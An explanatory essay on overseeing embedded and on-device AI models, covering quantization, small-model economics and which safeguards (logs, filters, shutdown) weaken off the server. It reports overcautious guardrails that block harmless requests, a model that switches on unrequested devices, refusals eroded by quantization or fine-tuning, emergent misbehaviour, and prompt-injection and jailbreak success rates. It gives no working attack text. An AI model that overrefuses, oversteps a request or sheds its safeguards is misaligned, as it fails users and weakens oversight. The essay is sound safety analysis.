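# Overseeing Thousands of Cheap Embedded AI Models Instead of a Few General Agents

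## What are embedded models, and why are there so many of them?

An embedded model is an AI model built into a product, such as a phone, a car, an appliance or a business application. People often use one without knowing it is there. A general agent is an AI system that plans and acts across many kinds of task, and its developer usually runs it in data centres. Much of the thinking about alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and oversight (noticing when they do not, and correcting them) assumes a general agent whose developer can watch it at work, change it and switch it off. This assumption often fails for embedded models, because many companies build them into many products, and a copy may be on a machine that its developer cannot reach.

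Even a plumbing firm with four employees may use several AI models. The owner's iPhone summarises messages with a model stored on the phone, and passes harder requests to a larger model on a server. The firm's van keeps its lane with a neural network that runs on board, since a steering correction cannot wait for a mobile signal. The invoicing program has a button that drafts replies to customers by sending the text to a large model in a data centre. The program's maker rents that model from an AI developer. Nobody at the firm chose any of these models; they came with the phone, the van and the program. One employee did choose a model, a free one downloaded to the office laptop to sort receipts.

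### Three arrangements

Where a model runs, how general it is, and who can change it are separate questions, though people who talk about "small local AI" tend to treat them as one. The plumbing firm's models show that the answer to one question doesn't determine the others. The van's network runs locally and does one job, and only the manufacturer can change it. The model on the laptop also runs locally, but it can write code and poems as well as sort receipts, and the employee can alter it at will. The invoicing model is remote and very general, and its developer could replace it overnight without the firm noticing.

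Where a model runs and who can change it give three arrangements that matter for oversight.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who can change it | In the plumbing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model behind a product | On its provider's servers | The provider, for every customer at once | Invoicing program |
| On-device model managed by a vendor | On the user's device | The vendor, through updates that the device has to receive | Phone and van |
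| Open-weight model that nobody manages | Wherever someone has put a copy | Whoever holds the copy, and not the original developer | Receipt sorter |

The table has no column for generality because any row can include narrow or general models. A single product can also span two rows, as the iPhone does.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, copy and change. The formal definition of open-source AI also requires a data recipe, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with one. An open-weight model can still be managed. If a company builds one into an app and sends out corrected versions, that copy belongs in the middle row of the table. The receipt sorter belongs in the bottom row because no one has taken on the job of sending out corrections.

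### Weights, derived models and memory

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. Inference means running the trained model on new input. A base model is a trained model that developers use to make other models, called derived models. Fine-tuning makes a derived model by training the base model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Pruning removes weights or whole blocks that have little effect on the output, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits.

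Language models can fit on phones largely because of quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 3 billion parameters takes 6 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, but 1.5 GB at 4 bits. A flagship phone such as Samsung's Galaxy S25 Ultra has 12 GB of working memory, according to *Proactive Computing* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without a request. The 16-bit version would therefore fill half the phone's memory, before counting the operating system and the user's apps, while the 4-bit version would fill an eighth. Watches and smart glasses have much less memory. *Proactive Computing* recommends limiting them to jobs like spotting a wake word or an odd sensor reading, and running heavier reasoning on the phone or a server.

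### Apple's 2026 models

Apple's third generation of Foundation Models, which it built with Google, shows how large a model a vendor can run on a phone despite its limited memory. Of the five models Apple lists, two run on the device: AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, with 20 billion. The other three run on servers. The most capable of these, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud and handles complex reasoning and tasks that involve operating other software.

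Twenty billion parameters take up 10 GB even at 4 bits each, which would leave almost no memory for anything else on a 12 GB phone. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash memory, the slower, larger storage that also holds photos and apps, and loads only part of it into working memory. This is possible because the model is sparse, meaning that most of its weights belong to "experts", blocks that stay idle unless selected. Standard sparse models choose experts again for every token (a word or part of one), and flash is too slow to swap weights that often. In Apple's design, a small block processes the whole prompt first and selects a set of experts for it. The phone copies those experts from flash, combines them with shared weights that are always active, and runs the result like an ordinary smaller model. During a long answer, it updates the selection occasionally. Between 1 and 4 billion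 parameters are active at once, and Apple sets the number in advance for each use. Its published tests of dictation and the new synthetic voices used 1 billion.

Only the better-equipped devices can run the larger model. In the Apple developer forum thread *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, an Apple employee listed them for the autumn 2026 release: the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, the M5 Vision Pro headset, and recent iPads and Macs with at least 12 GB of memory. Every other supported device gets only the 3-billion-parameter model. Before that release, all devices ran the same model, but the employee now advised developers to "plan to have different models". Two phones with the same operating system version and the same app may give different answers, so testing the app on one phone doesn't establish how it will behave on the other.

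All five models, on phones and servers alike, started from what Apple calls a "common initial foundation" and then specialised. Apple does not say whether that means a single set of starting weights or something looser. If the models share starting weights, a flaw in those weights could appear in all five.

### The economic case for small models

Some reasons for putting a model on the device have little to do with price. Mozilla's report describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. A lane-keeping system has to work in a tunnel. But price explains much of the number of embedded models, including the hosted ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the cost of running language models on standard tests between April 2024 and October 2025, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell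 by a factor of five to ten per year. It attributes roughly a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition. On one science test, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A feature that needed an expensive model one year could run on a cheap one the next, so companies could add it to products that would never have justified the earlier cost.

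In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues make the best-known argument for giving much of this work to small models. They call a language model small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough to serve one user's agent. They wrote that most models under 10 billion parameters would count in 2025. The size limit rises as devices improve, and Apple's 20-billion-parameter phone model already meets the definition.

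Agent software breaks a job into steps and calls a language model at many of them, mostly for repetitive tasks like sorting a request into a category, pulling a date out of a letter, or filling in a form that another program will read. Developers write long prompts to restrict a powerful general model to these narrow tasks, and Belcak and colleagues question why anyone should pay for its other abilities. Serving a model of 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller model takes a few hours on graphics processors, so a developer can fix or add a behaviour overnight. It can also learn a single output format thoroughly, which matters when its output goes to a program that fails if a bracket is misplaced.

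Developers can use data from a running system to train small models to take over some of the large model's work. Belcak and colleagues propose that developers log each call, remove personal data, group similar requests, and fine-tune a small model for each group. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. If a small model falls short, distillation from the large one can help. They would still use a large model, but sparingly, for open-ended conversation and hard reasoning.

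The most common objection to small models is that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on narrow tasks. Advocates of small models answer that the studies behind this belief keep the model's design fixed and ignore fine-tuning, and that a well-built agent has already divided its problem into parts too simple for deep understanding to matter much. This answer is convincing for form-filling, but less so for work that is hard to divide. *AgenticQwen* (2026), which presents a family of small models for operating software tools and describes a case of their use in production, acknowledges that these models still have difficulty with highly open-ended tasks and very long documents.

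Belcak and colleagues are less sure about centralisation, where they say "the jury is still out". A data centre that serves one general model to everybody can keep its chips busy around the clock, while a specialised model may sit idle between requests and somebody has to be paid to maintain it. They also accept that large hosted models have a long head start. By their figures, investors put $57 billion into hosting infrastructure in 2024, for a market in model access worth $5.6 billion. One reader, Alexei Novikov, argued in a letter that NVIDIA published beside the paper that a single large reasoning model might replace the whole chain of small steps. Novikov also supported the paper's case by noting that secrecy rules prevent many banks from sending their data to an outside model.

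*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, October 2026) tested the idea on an open-source home-automation program connected to real devices in a household and an office. The program makes five kinds of call to a language model, which the study evaluated separately. Three are short calls that identify the type of request, classify the action, and turn a sentence into commands for particular devices. The two longer ones plan an automation and write its code. Nine models were run through 280 cases. On four of the five kinds of call, the best all-round local model did not differ significantly from the best hosted one, though on device commands the hosted model did better in every case where their results differed. The clear exception was writing code, where the local model scored 80% and the hosted model 100%.

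Device commands took 81% of the spending on hosted models because each prompt listed every device in the building. These commands were easy enough that a 12-billion-parameter local model got 95.7% of them right. In a live trial where a person judged the outcomes, using the hosted model only for planning and code succeeded in 39 of 43 cases. This matched the result of using the hosted model for everything, at 28% of the cost. Running everything locally succeeded in 35 cases. The trial covered one building, and the local models ran on a desktop AI computer with 128 GB of memory, so the result does not carry over to a phone.

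The same experiment also revealed a failure that average scores hide. When someone asked for a device that the building did not have, one small model switched something on anyway in 87% of cases. Another returned an empty list of commands to every request, possible or not, which a careless tester could mistake for perfect caution. Most of the wrong commands named a real device in the building that nobody had mentioned, so a filter that blocks non-existent devices would have let them through. Size was a poor guide to performance, since a model with 4 billion parameters did worse at device commands than its sibling with 2 billion. The economic case still holds up fairly well, but a developer has to establish that each model is "powerful enough" for each role, which requires a lot of testing when there are thousands of products.

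Adoption seems likely to continue. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation and back-end business work, and that this will draw investment into efficient models for particular fields.

### How far consumer hardware trails the frontier

The other reason is that models small enough to run on ordinary machines have become good. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how far the best open models that fit on a single high-end gaming card lag behind the best models anywhere. A card with 32 GB of memory, which then cost under $2,500, can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. That estimate allows 0.54 bytes per parameter (slightly more than 4 bits), plus several gigabytes for overhead and for the model's running record of the text it has processed. Epoch AI found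 a lag of 6 to 12 months. The lag was 7.4 months on a test of graduate-level science questions and 12.4 months on a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Epoch AI added that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

No direct update has appeared. In late November 2026, the August 2025 figure was still the latest for consumer cards in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings. The newer estimates are for open models of any size, including ones that need a rack of servers. Epoch AI put that gap at four months on average in May 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber skills in October. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured 93 days for the leading open model on 3 December. A model that fits on one card can be no better than the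 best open model of any size, so these estimates give a minimum for the consumer gap but don't show how much larger it might be.

Public benchmarks probably also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months when the test questions are public and by eight to ten months when they are private. The private figure is more trustworthy because public questions can leak into training data.

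*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on a widely used index of model ability rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's maximum memory did not change. But that is the most expensive MacBook Pro on sale, and a phone has about a tenth of the memory. Models that run on phones must trail by more than those that run on gaming cards, though none of these estimates shows by how much.

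### Embedded does not mean narrow

Many embedded models can do more than their products do, though some, like the van's lane-keeping network, cannot. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an app that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and runs entirely on the phone. Its makers set a limit of 60 seconds per answer, and on their flagship test phone it took about 19 seconds with the graphics processor and 43 without. Nurses see a reference tool for their profession, but the app runs on Gemma 4, a general open-weight model from Google that other people use for conversation and programming. Models from the same family switched on the lights in the home-automation test.

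The same goes for the model that Google's Chrome browser downloads to users' computers and for Apple's phone models, which write, summarise and transcribe. It applies most of all to the invoicing program, whose single button may call one of the most capable models in the world. The prompt and buttons around these models limit what they are used for, but the weights keep their other abilities. Anyone who gets past the prompt or copies the weights out of the app has a general model. Any argument that many narrow models are safer than a few general agents therefore depends on how many of the models are narrow themselves, rather than general models inside narrow products.

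## Which safeguards stop working when a model leaves the data centre?

A company that hosts a model can test it before release and control it afterwards. Every request passes through the company's servers, so it can filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, and compare accounts to find and suspend people who spread the same abuse across several of them. If the model itself turns out to be faulty, the company can change it for everyone within hours or switch it off.

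Except for testing, these controls depend on requests reaching the company's servers and on nobody else having a copy of the weights. Embedded models often fail to meet one or both conditions. The table is written from the point of view of the company with the most control in each arrangement: the model's provider, the device's vendor, or the original developer of the open weights.

| Safeguard | Hosted model behind a product | On-device model managed by a vendor | Open-weight model that nobody manages |
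|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Survives | Survives, but there are more kinds of device to test | Weakens: the developer can't test later changes |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Survives | Weakens: filters have to be small | Disappears, unless the holder adds a filter |
| Keeping logs | Survives, unless a privacy promise rules it out | Mostly disappears | Disappears |
| Spotting abuse across accounts | Weakens: the provider may see only the product's maker | Mostly disappears | Disappears |
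| Suspending users | Weakens, for the same reason | Weakens: an offline copy keeps running | Disappears |
| Changing the model within hours | Survives | Weakens: each device has to install the update | Disappears |
| Switching the model off | Survives | Weakens: the order reaches only connected devices | Disappears |

Even a hosted model is harder to oversee when people use it through another company's product. The developer of the model in the plumbing firm's invoicing program may see only one customer, the program's maker, even though thousands of small firms use the program. Unless the maker passes on an identifier for each firm, the developer cannot tell which of them is misusing the model, and suspending the maker's account would cut off all of them. Control over individual firms therefore falls to the program's maker, which may have nobody working on AI safety.

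### Why a device is harder to control

A device may be offline when its vendor needs to reach it, and even a connected device can run an old model for a long time. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, the on-device model changes when the user updates the operating system, so a user who delays the update keeps the old model.

The owner also has the device in hand, so they can keep it disconnected and, with enough skill, may be able to copy the weights or replace the software around them. Phone makers try to prevent this. On the laptop with the receipt sorter, the employee has no protection to break, because they already have the weights and can delete a filter or train the model further until it stops refusing requests. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), a study of safety checks around small models, observes that local deployment moves safety work from model providers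 to the developers who deploy the models; for the receipt sorter, that developer is whoever downloaded it.

Memory and battery limit the checks that a device can run. Hosted services use guardrails, which are separate filters or small models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. These guardrails often have 7 billion parameters or more. At 4 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter guardrail takes 3.5 GB, more than twice as much as the 3-billion-parameter phone model it would protect. It would also use battery power on every request.

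Privacy promises remove the logs a vendor could search for misuse. Google's small phone model, Gemini Nano, runs inside an Android system service called AICore. Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation states that AICore keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing them and has no direct internet access. These are good protections for users, but they leave Google without a central log. Someone could try a thousand wordings of a forbidden request on their own phone, and nobody would see the repeated attempts, which would be visible on a server. Vendors can still collect some telemetry (data a device sends back about how it is working), but it reveals much less than a full log.

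Hosted models can lose their logs in the same way. Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute, the server system for its larger models, never stores users' data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. Apple has given up those logs, but it can still replace the model without waiting for users to install anything.

### What improves

A break-in at a data centre cannot expose text that never left the device, and a server failure does not stop a lane-keeping system or a midwife's reference app. An attacker who gets into one phone has one person's data. The main exception is the update system, which still reaches every device.

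Local processing doesn't guarantee privacy. Chung and Badhe (2026) point out in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that it determines only where the computation happens. An assistant that prepares someone for a meeting might combine the calendar with private email, infer that a colleague is ill, store that inference and later put it in a draft to a client. It could do all of this on the laptop. Anyone with access to the device could also read the stored material, which matters to people who share a computer with an abusive partner or whose employer manages their laptop.

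Chung and Badhe, who both work at Google, compared the public documentation of four systems: Apple's on-device models, Private Cloud Compute, Gemini Nano and Microsoft Recall, which saves snapshots of a user's screen for later search. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave all four systems a 1 both for limiting which data a task may use and for keeping information from one part of a person's life out of another. They could not determine for any of the four whether users get proper notice when a feature calls on another program or sends data elsewhere. They ran no tests on devices, so a low score may reflect thin documentation rather than weak protection.

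### How guardrails work on a device

Apple trains its on-device model to handle sensitive subjects with care and surrounds it with separate guardrail models, which have versions for different languages. In *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, an Apple safety engineer explained that the guardrails check the developer's instructions and the user's words as well as the model's output. The output check is meant to catch harmful answers when someone has worded a prompt to slip past the input check. Developers are supposed to add their own protections, such as an allergy warning in a recipe app. The engineer said that a problem gets through only if every layer misses it, and told developers that "you are still responsible for the experience in your app".

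Google's design is similar. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes safety training in the base model and filters on input and output. A small block of extra weights between these two layers adapts the model to a particular app, and Google includes safety examples for that app when training the block.

Apple's guardrails and its model's trained behaviour can each block a request without the other. In the Apple forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, which began during the 2025 test releases, many app developers complained that the guardrails blocked harmless requests. One developer building a camping assistant had more than half of the prompts blocked, including questions about purifying water. Another found that the system would not name the capital of France, or of any real country, but would answer for Gondor and Westeros. The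 next test release fixed that problem. An Apple employee apologised for the false alarms and recommended a setting that turns the guardrails off for jobs like summarising news, but warned that the model might still refuse.

Apple released guardrails in February 2026 that were meant to block harmless content less often, but false alarms continued. A developer testing iOS 27 reported in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that a snooker app failed whenever someone asked about the player Judd Trump. A more permissive setting fixed this for plain text, but not for the structured output the app needed to display a player's card. Such reports are anecdotes from people with a reason to complain and don't establish an overall error rate, and Apple's 2026 overview of its models doesn't give one either.

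In *A First Look*, the security company CyCraft tested Apple's 2025 model with 196 attempts at prompt injection, which is text meant to override a model's instructions. Apple's two layers together stopped 70.4% of them, about as many as Qwen3-4B, an ordinary open model of similar size, which stopped 69.5%.

### What the research systems achieve

Limited memory does not always rule out a useful filter. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 15 million parameters, which would take about 30 MB at 16 bits each. It classifies each prompt as answerable or not before the main model reads it. Because the filter is separate from the main model, it still helps if compression has removed some of that model's safety training.

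The filter was tested with seven small models from 2023 and 2024 on sets of 50 and 120 harmful prompts. Without it, three of the models gave unsafe replies to more than 80% of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter cut unsafe replies by at least 87% on average, an average that includes prompts using two published methods for getting round refusals. On three Android phones, the oldest a Samsung S21, it added about 135 milliseconds per request, a delay few users would notice.

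It is harder to judge how often the filter blocks harmless requests. Nakka and colleagues report that it sorted 94% of prompts correctly, close to server guardrails more than a hundred times its size. But both test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. On a separate dataset that the team built and that includes harmless prompts, the filter misjudged 2.9% of one class and 1.6% of the other, so it wrongly blocked at most 2.9% of the harmless prompts. The rate could be higher with real users, whose questions are more varied, and the filter doesn't learn from new questions.

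SAFESHIELD does more checking and blocks more harmless requests. It screens the prompt, works out what the user wants, looks for supporting documents, and checks the answer before releasing it. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a 4-billion-parameter model using HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful prompts. The model gave unsafe answers to 63 prompts without SAFESHIELD and to one with it. Nearly all of the benefit came from screening the prompt. Removing the final check made no difference on this test, though that check also looks for made-up facts, which HarmBench doesn't measure.

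On a different set, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, SAFESHIELD stopped 88% of the harmful ones, compared with 69% for the bare model. It also blocked 10.5% of the harmless ones, up from 1.5%. Stopping 38 more harmful prompts may be worth blocking 18 more harmless ones when half of all requests are harmful, as they were in this test. In an ordinary app almost none are, so users would mostly notice that about one harmless request in ten is blocked.

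On HarmBench, the model protected by SAFESHIELD took an average of 0.3 seconds per request, compared with 2.5 for the bare model, because the protected system rejected most prompts before writing anything. When the researchers removed the prompt screen, more requests went all the way through, and the average rose to 4.0 seconds with the final checks and 2.4 without them. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating such differences as the time taken by a single stage, but the final checks clearly add a lot of delay. One of them makes the model write several versions of its answer and compares them, which would be a heavy load for a phone. The researchers don't name the hardware they used.

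How a developer connects the checks also matters. In one experiment, the prompt screen still recorded its rejections, but they no longer stopped the requests. The share of harmful requests that the system caught fell from 81.5% to 54%. A company could buy a good guardrail and lose much of its protection through a mistake like this, and with embedded models, thousands of companies could make one.

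A guardrail that works for one model may also do little for another. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues at Intel, 2026) describes a wrapper that combines keyword rules, added safety instructions, labels on untrusted text and a check on the output. In the largest comparison, of six models, it reduced unsafe output significantly for only two, from 12.9% to 7.1% and from 10.2% to 3.6%. An earlier version, which the team had developed on one model, seemed to make a second model worse. The second model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 10.7%, though the test was small enough for the rise to be chance. The researchers suspected that the model might be treating instructions meant to reduce needless refusals as permission. The keyword rules flagged 38.7% of attacks in plain text but only 0.4% of attacks with a simple disguise, until the team added a step that cleans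 up the text first. None of these tests ran on a phone or an appliance, but they suggest that a vendor should retest its guardrails each time it changes the model.

### Rules based on training compute or company size

Much recent AI law focuses on the developers of the largest models, often identified by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. As enacted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

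Small models fall far below these lines. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each parameter and each token of training text:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 2.7 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/37 of the European threshold. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on the same text would take less than a fifth of the threshold. The threshold applies to each model separately, so ten thousand small models can all stay below it however many people use them.

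A rule based on company size would cover Apple and Google, but not a start-up that fine-tunes an open model for its app or the employee with the receipt sorter. Size and compute are also poor guides to how much harm a product can do. The van's lane-keeping network is tiny compared with a language model, but its mistakes can kill people.

There is still a good case for keeping special rules for frontier developers. Goemans, Altman and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, note in *Position* (2026) that only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, which makes those companies a natural place for safety work. Most products built on their models, such as language-learning apps and customer-service agents, add no dangerous new ability, and requiring their makers to run frontier safety tests might be neither feasible nor useful. The base model also limits what a product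 can do. The best-known demonstrations of what added software can achieve, including Google's bug-finding system Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier.

Goemans and colleagues argue that rules that apply only to the model are becoming less effective, because models can gain abilities after training. A developer can give a model tools, combine it with restricted data, or let it compute for longer on each question. One team got a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to match the high setting of o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, by repeatedly combining the Qwen model's own attempts at an answer. The extra computation would be slow on a phone and drain its battery, but a laptop on mains power could manage it. As small models improve in this way, more people can use a model of a given ability without going through a provider that could refuse them.

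Goemans and colleagues would therefore add rules for companies that build powerful systems on top of models, for how organisations manage risk, and for cloud providers, which might check customers' identities or watch for suspicious patterns of use. They accept that regulators would struggle to identify which of the many builders matter, that rules for organisations work badly for open-weight models, and that cloud monitoring faces legal and technical obstacles. Embedded models pose a more basic problem, because cloud providers can't monitor a model running on someone's phone.

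There is a strong case for using both approaches because they deal with different dangers. Training compute is a reasonable trigger for rules about rare and extreme abilities, which tend to appear first in the largest models. For embedded models, it would make more sense to base duties on what the product controls and how many people depend on it. Such duties could cover the phone, the van and the invoicing program, because a company is responsible for each. They would do little about the receipt sorter, where the last dependable chance to prevent harm is when its developer tests the model before publishing the weights.

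## What does a small model inherit from the model it was made from?

A derived model usually keeps most of its base model's knowledge and skills, along with many of its flaws. It is harder to predict what the model will lose. It may refuse harmful requests less reliably, make more mistakes in exact output formats and recall fewer rare facts, while its ordinary benchmark scores hardly change. A company that checks only those scores may ship a model that behaves differently from the base model its developer tested for safety.

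The receipt sorter on the plumbing firm's laptop is probably a compressed copy. Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, and third parties often make them with a single command (Kaya, 2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*).

### Why benchmark scores miss the damage

A language model gives every possible next token a score. Quantization rounds the model's weights, which shifts all the scores slightly. If the top two scores are far apart, the same token stays on top, but if they are close, the order can flip. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that these flips make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. The two effects mostly cancel out in average accuracy. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a finding that quantization flipped 5% to 13.6% of answers in models whose accuracy fell by less than 2%.

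Refusals are especially vulnerable to compression because whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply. If one of those tokens changes, the rest of the reply may change too. Compression methods are also designed to keep errors low on sample text, which rarely includes harmful requests.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including pruning and quantization, and tested them on 16 short-answer tasks. Each model failed the tasks in much the same order regardless of the type of damage. Tasks with small margins failed early, as did facts with rare answers. The models kept the ability to choose an answer from a list longest, and lost the ability to write the answer inside a fixed template much sooner. Many standard benchmarks are multiple choice, so they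 test the format that compression harms least. The order did not hold for long answers, so it can't be used to predict refusals.

A model quantized to 4 bits can keep most of its accuracy and still refuse fewer harmful requests. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its multiple-choice accuracy best of all the models at 4 bits, losing 1.7% on one set of medical questions. It also had the largest loss of safety, as its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell 17.8%.

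### How much does quantization weaken refusals?

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. The worst case was a GPTQ copy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. AI models judged the replies, though a second judge agreed about all nine cases.

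*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found a much smaller average effect. The researchers tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and used human labels to correct the automatic scores. Quantization to 4 bits raised harmful compliance by 2.6 points. A detector that searched for refusal phrases recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals, even after the researchers had fixed its worst faults. The original version had missed refusals from one model family because the refusals contained curly apostrophes.

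Although the average change is small, the models differ widely. Measured with the corrected phrase detector, SmolLM2-1.7B failed to refuse 18.5% more of the harmful prompts, while Llama-3.2-1B changed by only 0.4 points. The same Llama model lost 68 points in Kadadekar's audit, which also quantized it to 4 bits but used a different method.

Kaya's experiment helps explain why the number of bits is a poor guide. Kaya measured the error that 4-bit rounding introduced into the weights of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. For the two models whose behaviour shifted, Kaya also made control copies with errors of the same size in a scrambled pattern.

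The real rounding errors had opposite effects on those two models. When Kaya forced replies to begin with eight tokens of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% before quantization. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (prompts worded to get past a model's refusals), down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. The third model showed no significant change.

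The scrambled errors had an average effect close to zero, whereas doubling or halving the real errors changed behaviour roughly in proportion. Refusals therefore depended on the particular errors that rounding introduced. Converting the models to another common 4-bit format changed neither model's behaviour.

Damage from compression is easier to notice when it is severe. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B gave incoherent replies to 42% of the prompts in a refusal test, compared with 3% for the original. Its score on a programming test also fell from 41% to 9%, so an ordinary benchmark would have caught the problem. The 4-bit copy of the larger Qwen3-4B is more worrying because its damage is harder to notice. It followed explicit instructions almost as well as the original (82% compared with 83%), but it went along with 54% of deceptive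 requests, up from 43%.

### Repairing a quantized model

The best-known attempt at repair is *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2025). *Q-resafe* compares four existing quantization methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, which answered 0.3% and 9.2% of harmful requests before quantization. AWQ compresses a model without training it further, while the other three methods also fine-tune it on sample conversations. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama answered after quantization, when the sample conversations were harmless.

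| Bits per weight | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% | 12.4% |

At 4 bits, the three methods with fine-tuning also raised Gemma's harmful-response rate, to between 21% and 39%. Llama's score on a standard test of conversation quality, originally 6.65 out of 10, stayed between 6.40 and 6.71 at 4 bits. Ten harmful examples in the fine-tuning data were enough to raise Llama's harmful-response rate to between 71% and 85%.

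Q-resafe uses the original model's answers to train the quantized one. Both models answer the same prompts, and the method labels the original's answer as the better of each pair. It then estimates which weights matter most for safety and adjusts only those to make the quantized model more likely to give the preferred answers. At 4 bits, this took 1.2 hours of GPU time, and Llama then answered 1.8% of harmful requests. Gemma answered harmful requests at a rate 0.9 percentage points above its original rate.

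Chen and colleagues' standard setting adjusts 60% of the weights, though they describe the adjustment as selective. When they limited it to 20%, Llama answered 13.9% of harmful requests. They also tried a version without training, which keeps the critical weights at 16 bits and quantizes the rest to 4. On a harsher test that varies how the model picks its words, the original Llama answered 25.1% of harmful requests, the AWQ copy 42.4% and the repaired copy 25.0%. Either repair can at best bring a copy back to about the level of the original, so the original's weaknesses remain.

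Compression can improve safety if developers design it to do so. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights associated with harmful replies and reduced the rate of unsafe output to about 4% in two Mistral models.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards too

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can erode a model's safeguards even when the person doing it means no harm. An app developer might train a model on thousands of polite customer-service exchanges and then find it more likely to answer dangerous questions. This training rewards helpful answers, and the examples contain few refusals, so they don't maintain the earlier safety training.

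Later work found that narrow training can have broad effects. In one case, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that such misbehaviour spreads more readily to prompts that share the training data's task than to those that share its subject. A developer who fine-tunes a model to give advice about plumbing should therefore test the advice it gives on other subjects, as well as its other answers about plumbing.

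Researchers have proposed several defences, but skilled attackers have defeated many of them. One more formal method, from *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025), calculates a region around the current weights in which the model provably keeps a chosen property, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If an update would move the weights outside that region, the method moves them back to the nearest permitted point. The guarantee holds whatever data the developer trains on, but it covers only properties that someone has specified and measured. Refusing dangerous requests in any wording is much harder to specify than accuracy on a labelled set of images.

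### Small models and exact formats

A model that controls a product has to write commands that another program can read. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (Shahriar and Mastoi, 2026) tested five open models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 100 requests to use a weather service, web search, calculator, email program or to-do list. Each prompt named the tool and gave every value the model needed, so the model only had to put them into JSON, a text format with strict rules about brackets and quotation marks.

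In the best result, from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a parser recovered correct calls from 79% of replies. It removed formatting marks, cut out the text between the first and last curly brackets, and checked whether it contained the right tool and values. Only 5% of the replies were valid JSON from beginning to end, with nothing around them. Those five replies were the only ones out of 1,000, across all models and settings, to meet this stricter standard.

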